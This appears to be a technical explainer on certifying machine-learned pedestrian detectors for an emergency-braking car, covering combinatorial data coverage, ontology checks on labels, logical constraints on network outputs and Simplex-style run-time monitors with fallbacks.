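| Movement | standing, crossing from the left, crossing from the right, walking along the road |
| Clothing | dark, light, patterned, reflective |
| Hidden by | nothing, parked car, hedge, another person |
| Part visible | all, 80 to 99%, 65 to 80%, 50 to 65% |
| Light | sun, overcast, dusk, street lamps |
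| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Car's speed | up to 15, 15 to 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 60 km/h |

Eight attributes with four values each give 4⁸ = 65,536 full combinations. At 100 pictures per combination, the carmaker would need more than 6.5 million pictures, many of scenes that rarely occur. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer pictures. There are 28 ways to choose two attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 448 pairs. Each picture contains 28 of them, so covering them all takes at least 16 pictures, and a real list needs only somewhat more.

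Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage for combinations of t values as:

coverage = combinations of t values that appear in the data / all valid combinations of t values

If the carmaker's pictures contain 430 of the 448 pairs, pairwise coverage is 96 per cent. The collection team can then film the 18 missing pairs, which might include wheelchair users in snow.

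Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three attribute values appear together. The data may include children at dusk, children in dark clothing and dark clothing at dusk, but no child in dark clothing at dusk. The eight attributes give 3,584 combinations of three values, and a list of 30 pictures can contain at most 1,680 of them.

For ordinary software, this is often acceptable. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90 per cent of failures. That figure does not carry over easily to neural networks. A program that branches on "child" and "dusk" treats every child at dusk alike, but a network receives pixels, so a correct answer for one child reveals little about the next. Each combination therefore needs many pictures, and statistical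 methods are needed to determine how many.

Axioms reduce the count by ruling out impossible combinations. Suppose engineers add an axiom to the ontology that people are partly visible if occluded and fully visible otherwise. This rules out six pairs, such as "hidden by nothing" with "50 to 65% visible". That leaves 442 pairs and 40,960 full combinations. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software, uses such constraints and an optimisation solver to suggest the test that adds the most coverage.

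A wrong axiom can leave a real danger out of the plan. Under the faulty axiom that ruled out children on bicycles, the collection team would have no reason to film them, and coverage could still reach 100 per cent. An engineer should review the list of excluded combinations as carefully as the list of missing ones.

### Catching label errors with axioms

Suppose an annotator places a pedestrian's box a few metres too far back, inside the wall of a house. The ontology can forbid this:

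Person ⊓ ∃inside.Wall ⊑ ⊥

A program compares the positions of the labelled boxes and records facts such as Person(17), Wall(3) and inside(17, 3). The reasoner reports that these facts contradict the axiom, but it cannot determine which one is wrong, so a human has to check. The person's position may be off, the wall's box may be too large, or object 17 may be a life-sized figure on a poster.

*Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) tried a similar approach on OSDaR23, a railway data set, with nine error detectors written as rules in Python. One detects missing attributes, such as a track without an identification number. An OWL reasoner would not report that error, because under the open-world assumption it treats the missing number as unknown. This kind of check therefore has to treat missing facts as errors. A person reviewed the reported errors to find out how many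 were real, but this did not measure how many errors the rules missed.

Learned checks can supplement handwritten ones. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a tool that learns what is normal from existing labels. It found errors in two driving data sets from leading commercial labelling firms, some serious enough to threaten safety. Its precision was twice that of handwritten checks, but it found at most 75 per cent of the errors.

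Axioms can only catch labels that describe an impossible scene. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat, the labels describe an empty road, which the axioms allow. A detector that overlooks the same person is then scored as correct. If this happens to one test pedestrian in 1,000, the test cannot support a claim of one miss in 10,000.

### Generating scenarios for simulation

The ontology can also produce new scenes. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) models German motorways with 284 classes, 762 axioms and 75 rules. The program first builds every road layout that the design guidelines allow, then places vehicles on each one. It applies rules to find the manoeuvres each vehicle could make and to delete those that are impossible or forbidden. It adds the weather last.

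The program generated 1,016 scenes with three vehicles on one type of three-lane motorway in good weather, and 652 road set-ups without traffic, so the full catalogue would be enormous. Engineers can review the rules instead of the scenes, which takes much less work. But the rules ignored vehicle size, so the program could not place two motorcycles beside one lorry, and it generated no roads that depart from the guidelines. Bagschik and colleagues therefore recommend using recordings of real traffic as well.

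Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020), in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, automated the conversion of an ontology into attributes, values and constraints for combinatorial testing. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, then used this method on two prototype emergency-braking systems in a simulator. Their ontology, based on the test protocols of the safety-rating body Euro NCAP, describes the car, up to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. They compared it with random tests and with a search algorithm that keeps changing the scenarios that come closest to a crash. The totals for the first prototype were:

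| Method | Tests | Crashes | Crashes into the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 0 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 2 |
| Random, ten runs | 9,780 | 387 | 1 |
| Search, ten runs | 9,957 | 1,979 | 5 |

The pairwise tests missed one type of crash, contained only 42 per cent of the triples, and caused crashes no more often than random tests did. Search was by far the most efficient way to find crashes, but only two of its ten runs found the rarest type. On the second prototype, however, the pairwise tests caused 77 crashes, compared with an average of 34 for random testing. They also produced a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, which neither random testing nor search found in ten runs each.

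A developer who wants to find faults quickly should probably start with search. But combinatorial testing is useful for certification because it lets the carmaker state exactly which combinations it tried. Klück and colleagues leave open how many values must be combined to find all the faults in a driving system.

### Synthetic data

Some pictures have to be synthetic because it would be unethical to film children running in front of fast cars. Developers can alter real pictures, for example by darkening them, or render new ones in a simulator. In its guidance, EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. AMLAS requires the team to identify the differences between simulation and reality and demonstrate that they do not matter for safety. According to AMLAS, the simulator may also need its own approval.

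If most of the dangerous scenes in the training set come from a simulator, the network may learn to recognise the simulator's unnaturally clean edges instead of the danger. The carmaker can reduce this risk by also rendering plenty of harmless scenes.

Engineers can measure the gap between simulated and real performance by rebuilding real scenes in the simulator and running the detector on both versions. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 7 per cent of the real images but only 4 per cent of the simulated copies. If it also misses 8 per cent of simulated children running into the road, it may well exceed the 10 per cent limit in reality, because adding the three-point difference gives 11 per cent and scaling by the ratio of 7 to 4 gives 14.

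Comparing a simulator with reality requires real scenes, which are missing for the cases that made simulation necessary. Dummies on a test track can fill part of this gap, although they do not move quite like children. Klück and colleagues did not make this comparison, so some of the crashes they found might not happen on a real road, and their simulator might miss others that would.

### Attributes that nobody listed

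Every coverage figure depends on the list of attributes. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and a fourth attribute that a second network derived from the pixels. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the first network recognised 49 per cent of the images whose pairs of attribute values all appeared in the training data, and 18 per cent of the others.

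Coverage therefore helped identify the harder images. But when the researchers left out the fourth attribute, coverage no longer tracked the errors, because rotation barely affects the other three. Even with all four, a network that scored 99 per cent on upright digits misclassified half of the "covered" images. No engineer would have found the fourth attribute in an ontology.

The braking tests have a similar gap. *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) describes a scenario that ended safely on a dry road but in a crash on a wet one. The ontology Klück and colleagues used contains only moving objects, so even testing all its combinations would not include a wet road.

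Engineers can look for missing attributes by examining failures. If many of the pedestrians the detector misses have low sun behind them, the direction of the sun belongs on the list. Coverage measures can also help. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two from earlier research: how much of the operating conditions the recordings cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenarios. A low value for the second would reveal that the catalogue lacks a category for something in the recordings, such as a skateboarder. It would not reveal a problem with a person using a walking frame whom the annotators had labelled as an adult, because that person fits the catalogue even if the detector misses everyone with such a frame.

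## Building logical rules into the learned part

The ontology has helped to plan the data and catch wrong labels. Engineers can also use it to constrain the detector, for example to stop it from reporting one object as both a pedestrian and a cyclist. CERTAIN's *Neuro-Explicit Modeling*, a short statement from a European initiative on trusted AI, argues more generally that a network does not have to learn what engineers can represent explicitly.

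Engineers can penalize a network during training for breaking the rules, but this doesn't guarantee that it will obey them on new images. Correcting the network's output does guarantee that the output obeys the rules. Engineers can also have a logic program compute the final answer from the network's probabilities, so that every answer follows from the rules.

### How often detectors break rules

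Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured the problem on 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and labelled each box from a set of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "red traffic light" and "left pavement". The researchers added 243 rules, 214 of which forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red and green on one traffic light. Others limit who can perform an action. For example, anything labelled as crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists a few of the rules in plain words, including "A traffic light cannot turn left". Together the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

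Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90 per cent of their predictions. All six sometimes reported a light as both red and green, but many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. Two of the rules require labels to be present: every box must contain a road user or traffic light, and every road user must have a location. A detector that assigns no labels to a box breaks both, and the average prediction broke about two rules. The detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence about current ones.

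### Rules as a penalty in training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a term to the training loss that measures how far the outputs are from obeying a rule. The network gives each label i a probability pᵢ. Suppose a program switched each label on or off at random with that probability. The semantic loss is based on the chance that the resulting combination x obeys the rule:

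semantic loss = −log Σ (x obeys the rule) [ Π (i on in x) pᵢ · Π (i off in x) (1 − pᵢ) ]

Take the rule that nobody is both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and a network that gives object 17 a probability of 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "cyclist":

| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Probability | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes |
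| no | no | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | yes |

The permitted combinations add up to 0.52, so the penalty is −ln 0.52 = 0.65. A training step on this penalty lowers both probabilities, and lowers "cyclist" more because it is less certain. This happens even if the object is a cyclist, since the rule contains no information about which label is right. A detector that never reported anyone would also incur no penalty under this rule. Developers therefore add the penalty, with a chosen weight, to the ordinary loss, which has to supply the information about the right label.

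*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) uses a different translation, which also covers comparisons between numbers. The condition a ≤ b has a penalty of max(a − b, 0), "and" adds penalties, and "or" multiplies them. The total is zero exactly when the rule holds. If the detector reports every label that scores above 0.5, the rule becomes "pedestrian ≤ 0.5 or cyclist ≤ 0.5". With scores of 0.8 for pedestrian and 0.6 for cyclist, the penalty is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. DL2 can also search near each training image for altered versions that break the rule, and train on those.

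*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic has several versions of "and" and "or", which give different results. If two incompatible labels have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.40, 0.48 or 0.60 under the three versions that Giunchiglia and colleagues tried. The mildest, the Łukasiewicz version, gives no penalty when both scores are 0.5, although a detector with a reporting threshold of 0.4 would report both labels.

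Whichever penalty formula the developers choose, a low average penalty over the training images does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule in use. An average semantic loss of 0.01 can come from 99 images with no penalty and one with a penalty of 1, on which the network gives the forbidden combination a probability of 63 per cent. Training can also leave some violations in place when this improves scores elsewhere, and the average does not include new images. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it.

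The experiments support this distinction. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid. Their penalty raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7 to 70 per cent, leaving 30 per cent invalid. On ROAD-R, penalties never significantly reduced the number of rule-breaking predictions.

Penalties can still make a network more accurate, especially when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the semantic loss for "exactly one digit per image" raised accuracy from 78 to 98 per cent. It made no difference when all the labels were available. On ROAD-R, at the looser standard for matching boxes, the Łukasiewicz penalty raised the detection score of four of the six detectors, left one unchanged and slightly lowered that of the other.

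Stricter rules can reduce accuracy. Fischer and colleagues required an image classifier to score "truck" above "dog" for every picture of a car, so that any mistakes would be less absurd. Compliance rose from 93.7 to 99.7 per cent with no loss of accuracy. When they required the same ranking for all slightly altered versions of each picture, compliance rose from 50 to 99 per cent, but accuracy fell from 91.9 to 89.0 per cent. Training took about twice as long with rules about the original pictures and about ten times as long with rules about altered ones.

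The penalty is used only in training, so the finished network runs as fast as before. During training, however, the penalty can take up too much memory. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a fuzzy penalty that needed more than 100 GiB until researchers stored the rules in a more compact form, which reduced the requirement to less than 25 GiB.

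### Correcting the output

A constraint layer is a last step that changes the network's scores until they obey the rules. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, start with rules of the form "every child is a person". If h stands for the network's own scores, the layer outputs:

child = h(child)
person = max(h(person), h(child))

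The final score for "person" can never be lower than the one for "child", so at any reporting threshold, an object that counts as a child also counts as a person. This follows from the definition of the maximum, so it holds for every image whatever the weights, and an assessor can check it by reading one line of code.

Lowering the score for "child" would satisfy the rule equally well. With a threshold of 0.5, the two repairs have opposite effects on the braking car:

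| | Child | Person | Report | Braking rule for persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.7 | 0.4 | child, but no person | does not apply |
| Raise "person" | 0.7 | 0.7 | child and person | applies |
| Lower "child" | 0.4 | 0.4 | nothing | does not apply |

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz also show that developers should adapt the training to the layer. Suppose a picture shows an adult, and the network scores "child" at 0.3 and "person" at 0.1. The layer raises "person" to 0.3. With the usual loss, training would raise "child", because that is the quickest way to raise "person". Their modified loss ignores a wrong label's contribution to a correct label's score, so training lowers "child" and raises "person".

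The same layer handles longer rules with "not", such as "if an image shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part". The correction takes time proportional to the number of rules, as long as no label depends, directly or through other rules, on its own absence. But these rules can only add labels, so they cannot express "not both red and green", the most common kind of rule in ROAD-R.

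For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore used a solver that searches for the lowest-penalty set of changes that satisfies all 243 rules. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case, but in their experiments the solver took at most about a millisecond per object. Corrections for a car with 50 objects in view could still take 50 milliseconds, half the time allowed for a brake command. The car's makers would need to set a time limit for the solver and define a safe response for when it runs over.

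Accuracy depended on how the solver chose which labels to change. When it changed as few labels as possible, all six detectors got slightly worse. Suppose a light scores 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green. Removing either label counts as one change, so this method may remove red, the more likely label. The researchers then weighted each change by the network's score and by how reliable the network usually is on that label. If it is equally reliable on both labels, the solver now removes green. With this weighting, no detector got worse.

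The best detector combined this correction with a Łukasiewicz penalty in training. Its outputs satisfied every rule, and its detection score rose from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100. The researchers reported the best of several settings for each detector, so part of this gain may come from that choice.

Later tools made such layers easier to use. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues) presents a framework for making any neural network comply with given requirements. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides a software package that reads the rules from a text file. It accepts logical rules and linear inequalities, such as the requirement that a patient's maximum temperature be at least as high as the minimum. Developers can train with the layer or attach it to a finished network that they cannot change. Training with the layer on ROAD-R raised the average detection score from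 28.8 to 30.3.

The rule file restores traceability, and the layer is ordinary software, so the usual development standards and coverage tests apply to it.

### Computing the answer with a logic program

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) treats the network's outputs as uncertain facts in a logic program, whereas corrections work on labels that the network has already scored. The program considers every combination of facts that could be true and adds up the probabilities of those in which the answer follows from the rules. Rules can contain variables, so one rule covers every object on the road. The semantic loss doesn't allow variables, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for each object (*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, 2024).

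For the braking car, two rules might be:

brake if a pedestrian is in the path
brake if a cyclist is in the path

Suppose the network classes an object as a pedestrian with probability 0.6, a cyclist with 0.3 and something harmless with 0.1, and puts it in the path with probability 0.9. The program calculates:

P(brake) = (0.6 + 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.81

If the car's braking threshold is 0.7, it will brake here. A simpler chain that accepted only labels with a score above 0.7 would report neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist, and the car would drive on. The program takes into account that both possibilities lead to the same action. However, its multiplication assumes that errors about the object's type and position are independent, which may not be true in fog.

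The calculation also allows training without labels for the intermediate facts. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of a game that the player wins if either of two coins lands heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. From photographs of the coins, the network estimates the probability of heads as 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The chance of a red ball is 0.5. The player loses only if both coins land tails and the ball is not red, so the chance of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. The program also calculates how fast this chance changes with each probability (0.4 per unit for the first coin and 0.05 for the second) and passes these slopes back to the network. The network can then learn to recognise heads from wins and losses alone. But a network trained this way may attach the wrong meaning to a symbol and still get the final answers right, a problem known as a reasoning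 shortcut.

The main computational difficulty is the number of combinations, which exceeds a billion for 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts. To avoid going through each one, DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit is then quick relative to its size, but Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially for some rules.

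Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, accept approximate probabilities in return for speed. One option replaces "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum. Another keeps only the k most likely derivations of an answer, with k = 1 as the default. For the object ahead of the braking car, these give:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.6 + 0.3) × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Minimum and maximum | min(max(0.6, 0.3), 0.9) | 0.60 |
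| Most likely derivation | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |

With a braking threshold of 0.7, the car would keep driving towards the person under either approximation. Developers would have to choose a threshold to suit the approximation they install, and repeat the tests if they changed the threshold or the approximation.

With the approximation, a Scallop program succeeded in 99.4 per cent of tests in a simple maze game after 50 practice games. The program used a network to recognise what was in each square and rules to plan the route. A network that learned the whole task succeeded in 84.9 per cent of tests after 50,000 practice games. The maze suits this method unusually well because a few exact rules describe everything except the contents of the squares.

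*Lobster* (2025) runs the same kind of program as Scallop on graphics processors and trains 1.2 to 16 times as fast, with identical results. Marra and colleagues describe methods that stop early and return guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the exact probability. These bounds suit safety decisions better than an approximation whose error is unknown. If the lower bound is already 0.75, the car can brake without waiting for the exact figure.

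### Rules and larger models

The models in these experiments were small by today's standards. Exact semantic loss was infeasible to compute for large language models, so *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) introduced an approximation and used it to make the models' text less toxic. Like exact semantic loss, the approximation encourages compliance with the rules but does not guarantee it.

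More recently, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trained a large vision-language model on step-by-step records of decisions by conventional driving planners, which apply explicit rules to discard unsafe manoeuvres and rank the rest. With three cameras, the average distance between the model's predicted path and the reference path over three seconds fell by 45 per cent, and its miss rate fell by 23 per cent. The model writes out its reasoning, which helps engineers find faults. But it inherits the planners' blind spots, and the paper warns that readable reasoning does not guarantee correct behaviour.

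Developers can also write the rules into a model's instructions. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested this with 16 models that process both images and text. Almost all of them did worst on rules that depended on the image. GPT-5.4 scored 40.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8, though newer models have since replaced both. One open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 22.2 to 1.4 when the user's request conflicted with the rule. Written instructions are therefore an even weaker basis for a certificate than a training penalty, because the next input can override them.

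A constraint layer can still check a large model's output if the model produces its results as a fixed list of labels. The guarantee then covers the list, but not any free text or driving path the model also generates.

### Which rules can be strict

A strict rule has to be true without exception. "Every child is a person" qualifies because it is true by definition. "Pedestrians cross at crossings" has exceptions, and Giunchiglia and colleagues deliberately left it out. A constraint layer that enforced it would have to alter the labels of anyone who crossed elsewhere, the people an emergency brake most needs to detect. Developers could apply a mild penalty to predictions that go against such a tendency, but for this car they should probably leave it out altogether.

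Even rules that look like definitions can be wrong. The example file in *PiShield* requires every traffic light to be red, yellow or green, and never two at once. But in Britain and Germany, lights show red and yellow together just before they turn green, and a light may also be switched off. A layer that enforces these rules would always turn a correct detection of red and yellow into a wrong one. A penalty based on the same rules would do less damage, because correct labels in the training data would counteract it.

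Checking each rule against labelled data can catch such mistakes, and ROAD-R kept only rules that all its labels satisfied. However, this check also removed the sensible rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car at once, because some labels were wrong.

Even when a rule is right, the correction can change the wrong label. Suppose low sun makes a green light look red, and the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.6. The weighted solver removes green and leaves a consistent but false report. For the braking car, raising the score for "person" protects better against missed pedestrians, but it can cause false alarms, the hazard that needed level D. The carmaker should run the detector on labelled test images with and without the layer, and count how often the layer corrects an error and how often it introduces one.

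### Outputs that obey every rule and are false

Marra and colleagues describe a network that is given images of three handwritten digits and must satisfy a single rule, that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by answering 0 for every image, since 0 + 0 = 0, even though almost all of those answers are wrong.

In a less artificial example, the best detector on ROAD-R broke none of the 243 rules but had a detection score of only 31.8 out of 100. The rules exclude impossible combinations of labels but leave 5 million possible ones, only one of which is right for any given box.

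The rules also apply only to boxes the detector has drawn, so they do not cover pedestrians it misses. Full compliance is therefore no evidence that the car meets its target for missed pedestrians.

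## Adding a monitor and a safe fallback

A second component with its own way of sensing the road can catch a pedestrian the detector has missed, which rules that act on the detector's output cannot do. Engineers call this pattern run-time assurance. A complex component proposes an action, a simple verified component checks it, and a fallback takes over when the check fails. In the braking car, the detector and the braking rule would still decide when to brake, but a monitor with a lidar would check for anything solid ahead and command full braking if they had not braked.

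### From sorting lists to flying aircraft

The pattern comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other control engineers proposed in 1998. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check runs through the list once to confirm the order. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast one does.

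A control command is harder to check than a list, because the computer often cannot determine whether the command is correct. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller could still recover, and rejects the command if it would not. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its sophisticated control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

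The standards organisation ASTM adapted the pattern for aviation in its standard F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It surrounds the unverified "complex function" with four verified components:

- An input manager removes invalid data and cross-checks the rest.
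- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- A switch passes on exactly one output at a time.
- A recovery function keeps the aircraft safe after a switch.

One example in the standard is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the complex function is the pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, then returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain.

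Designers have to set an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the monitor switches. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from sensing the problem to completing the recovery. Designers must also work out where the protection applies:

coverage = situations that a monitor covers ∩ situations that a fallback covers

The sign ∩ means both must hold. For example, fog shortens a lidar's range, so the braking car could lose its coverage at 60 km/h even though its brakes still work.

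### When the car has to switch

Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out. The braking car's rule follows from its stopping distance. At speed v, the car travels v·L during the delay L before the brakes act, then v²/2a while braking at deceleration a. With a safety margin m, the monitor must command braking as soon as the distance d to an obstacle satisfies:

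d ≤ v·L + v²/2a + m

Suppose the lidar measures every 0.05 seconds and the brake command takes 0.1 seconds, so L is 0.15 seconds, and the margin is 1 metre. At 60 km/h on a dry road, the switching distance is 2.5 + 17.4 + 1 = 20.9 metres.

| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.6 m | 9.2 m |
| 45 km/h | 12.6 m | 18.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 20.9 m | 31.3 m |

The car's main braking rule acts when stopping would leave less than 5 metres between the car and the person. At 60 km/h on a dry road, that happens 22.4 metres from the person, so the rule usually acts before the monitor. The road's grip makes a larger difference. A monitor that assumed a dry road would brake too late on a wet one, and the car would hit the person at about 35 km/h. If the monitor always assumed a wet road, it would brake about 10 metres too early on a dry one.

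Engineers can also solve the equation for the highest speed at which the monitor can prevent a collision. If D is the distance at which it reliably finds an obstacle, minus the margin, then:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With D at 24 metres, the limit is 66 km/h on a dry road but only 53 km/h on a wet one. The makers would have to either use a longer-range lidar or lower the approved speed in rain.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives such a limit for a simulated self-driving car. The limit is 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h, with braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 0.75 metres high. The monitor uses a geometric algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground in lidar data. The researchers used the angles of the laser beams to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given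 distance. The algorithm does not classify objects, because a car should not hit anything solid. In one fatal crash the researchers reviewed, the perception system changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers checked the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle the algorithm split into several boxes. They found no missed obstacles. But the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames, so the test covered far fewer than 7,565 separate obstacles.

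The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road. At 60 km/h the car takes about 2.2 seconds to stop, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.3 metres in that time. To rule out a collision, the monitor would have to brake for everyone within 3.3 metres of the car's path, including people standing on the pavement.

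### Logical, statistical and operational checks

The lidar monitor compares the detector's report with a second measurement. A monitor can also look for signs that the detector is unreliable, using three kinds of check.

A logical check tests whether an output violates an axiom or a physical law. For example, the monitor can flag a pedestrian whom the detector places 5 metres from where they were a tenth of a second earlier, because the person would have to be moving at 180 km/h. It can also flag a person who disappears from the middle of the lane between two images. These checks are exact and easy to trace to a requirement, but like the rules in a constraint layer, they cannot detect a pedestrian whom the detector never reports.

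A statistical check tests whether the input is unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution or novelty detection. A typical method compares the network's internal representation of the new image with those of known images and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The National Academies explain that this can fail because a network learns only the features its training task requires. If every pedestrian in the training data walked unaided, the network may have no feature for a walking frame, and its representation of a person using one will resemble those of known images.

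In tests on image classifiers, some monitors of this kind did no better than random guessing. Even a good detection rate may not be enough for a car. Suppose a novelty detector catches 95 per cent of novel images and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If the car's camera takes ten images a second, it takes 36,000 an hour. If 36 of these are novel, the detector catches about 34 of them but also raises about 1,800 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more novel images.

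Developers can estimate these rates by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data and using them as test cases. The National Academies warn that this works only if the omitted objects are representative of the novelties the system will encounter after deployment, which nobody can check in advance.

An operational check tests whether the car has left its approved conditions. Conventional sensors can measure some of these, such as speed and light. For others, such as fog, developers may have to train a classifier on examples from just inside and just outside the limits, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. One condition in the braking car's specification is that at least half of the person's body is visible, which the car cannot check without first finding the person.

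*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a learned component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. The component would then not pass a guess to later rules as a fact. In the braking car, "no person found" and "cannot tell" would be different symbols, and engineers could write a separate rule for each.

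### A lower level for the learned part

The main benefit for certification is that the learned part no longer has to meet the highest assurance level by itself. Sha describes a conventional example in which a flight guidance system certified to level C steers an autopilot certified to level A. But Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the complex function would need level A, so do the monitor, switch and fallback that keep it within bounds. This is practical because those components are small enough to certify with the usual methods.

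In aviation, adding a monitor and fallback could allow a learned part to contribute to a function at level A or B despite EASA's cap at level C. The applicant would still have to show that the monitor and fallback cover every hazardous failure. ASTM warns designers not to use this pattern to compensate for a badly designed complex function.

### When both miss the same pedestrian

Suppose the detector fails in one encounter in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of encounters, or one in 100,000. That is a tenth of the car's target failure rate of one in 10,000.

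The correct second factor is the monitor's miss rate in the encounters where the detector has already failed. This can be much higher than its average. Suppose both components use cameras, and low sun affects one encounter in 100:

| Light | Encounters | Detector fails | Monitor misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1,000 | 50 | 900 | 45 |
| Other light | 99,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.05 |
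| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | about 45 |

The detector still fails once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor still catches 99 per cent overall. But both now fail in 45 encounters per 100,000, 45 times the rate in the first calculation and more than four times the target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A second copy of the detector would not help, because both copies would make the same mistakes. According to *GURU* (2026), nuclear engineers regard software faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern in digital control systems, and their established defence is to use different designs. The same concern applies to some learned monitors. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that takes the same inputs as the model it checks and predicts how risky the model's output is. Such a monitor may recognise typical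 errors, but it cannot recover information that the camera did not capture.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor must not depend on anything upstream of the component it checks. If faulty software darkens the camera image before it reaches the detector, both the detector and a monitor using that image may miss a person. The paper allows the monitor to use information from functions it classes as independent, such as lane detection, but two functions count as independent as long as neither feeds the other. In the paper's experiment, one network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so a single bad input could still corrupt both.

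A monitor that uses lidar and a geometric algorithm should share fewer weaknesses with a detector that uses a camera and a neural network, but heavy fog affects both sensors. The carmaker should therefore test the monitor on encounters in which the detector failed. If the detector fails once per 1,000 encounters, the carmaker would need about 100,000 encounters to collect 100 failures.

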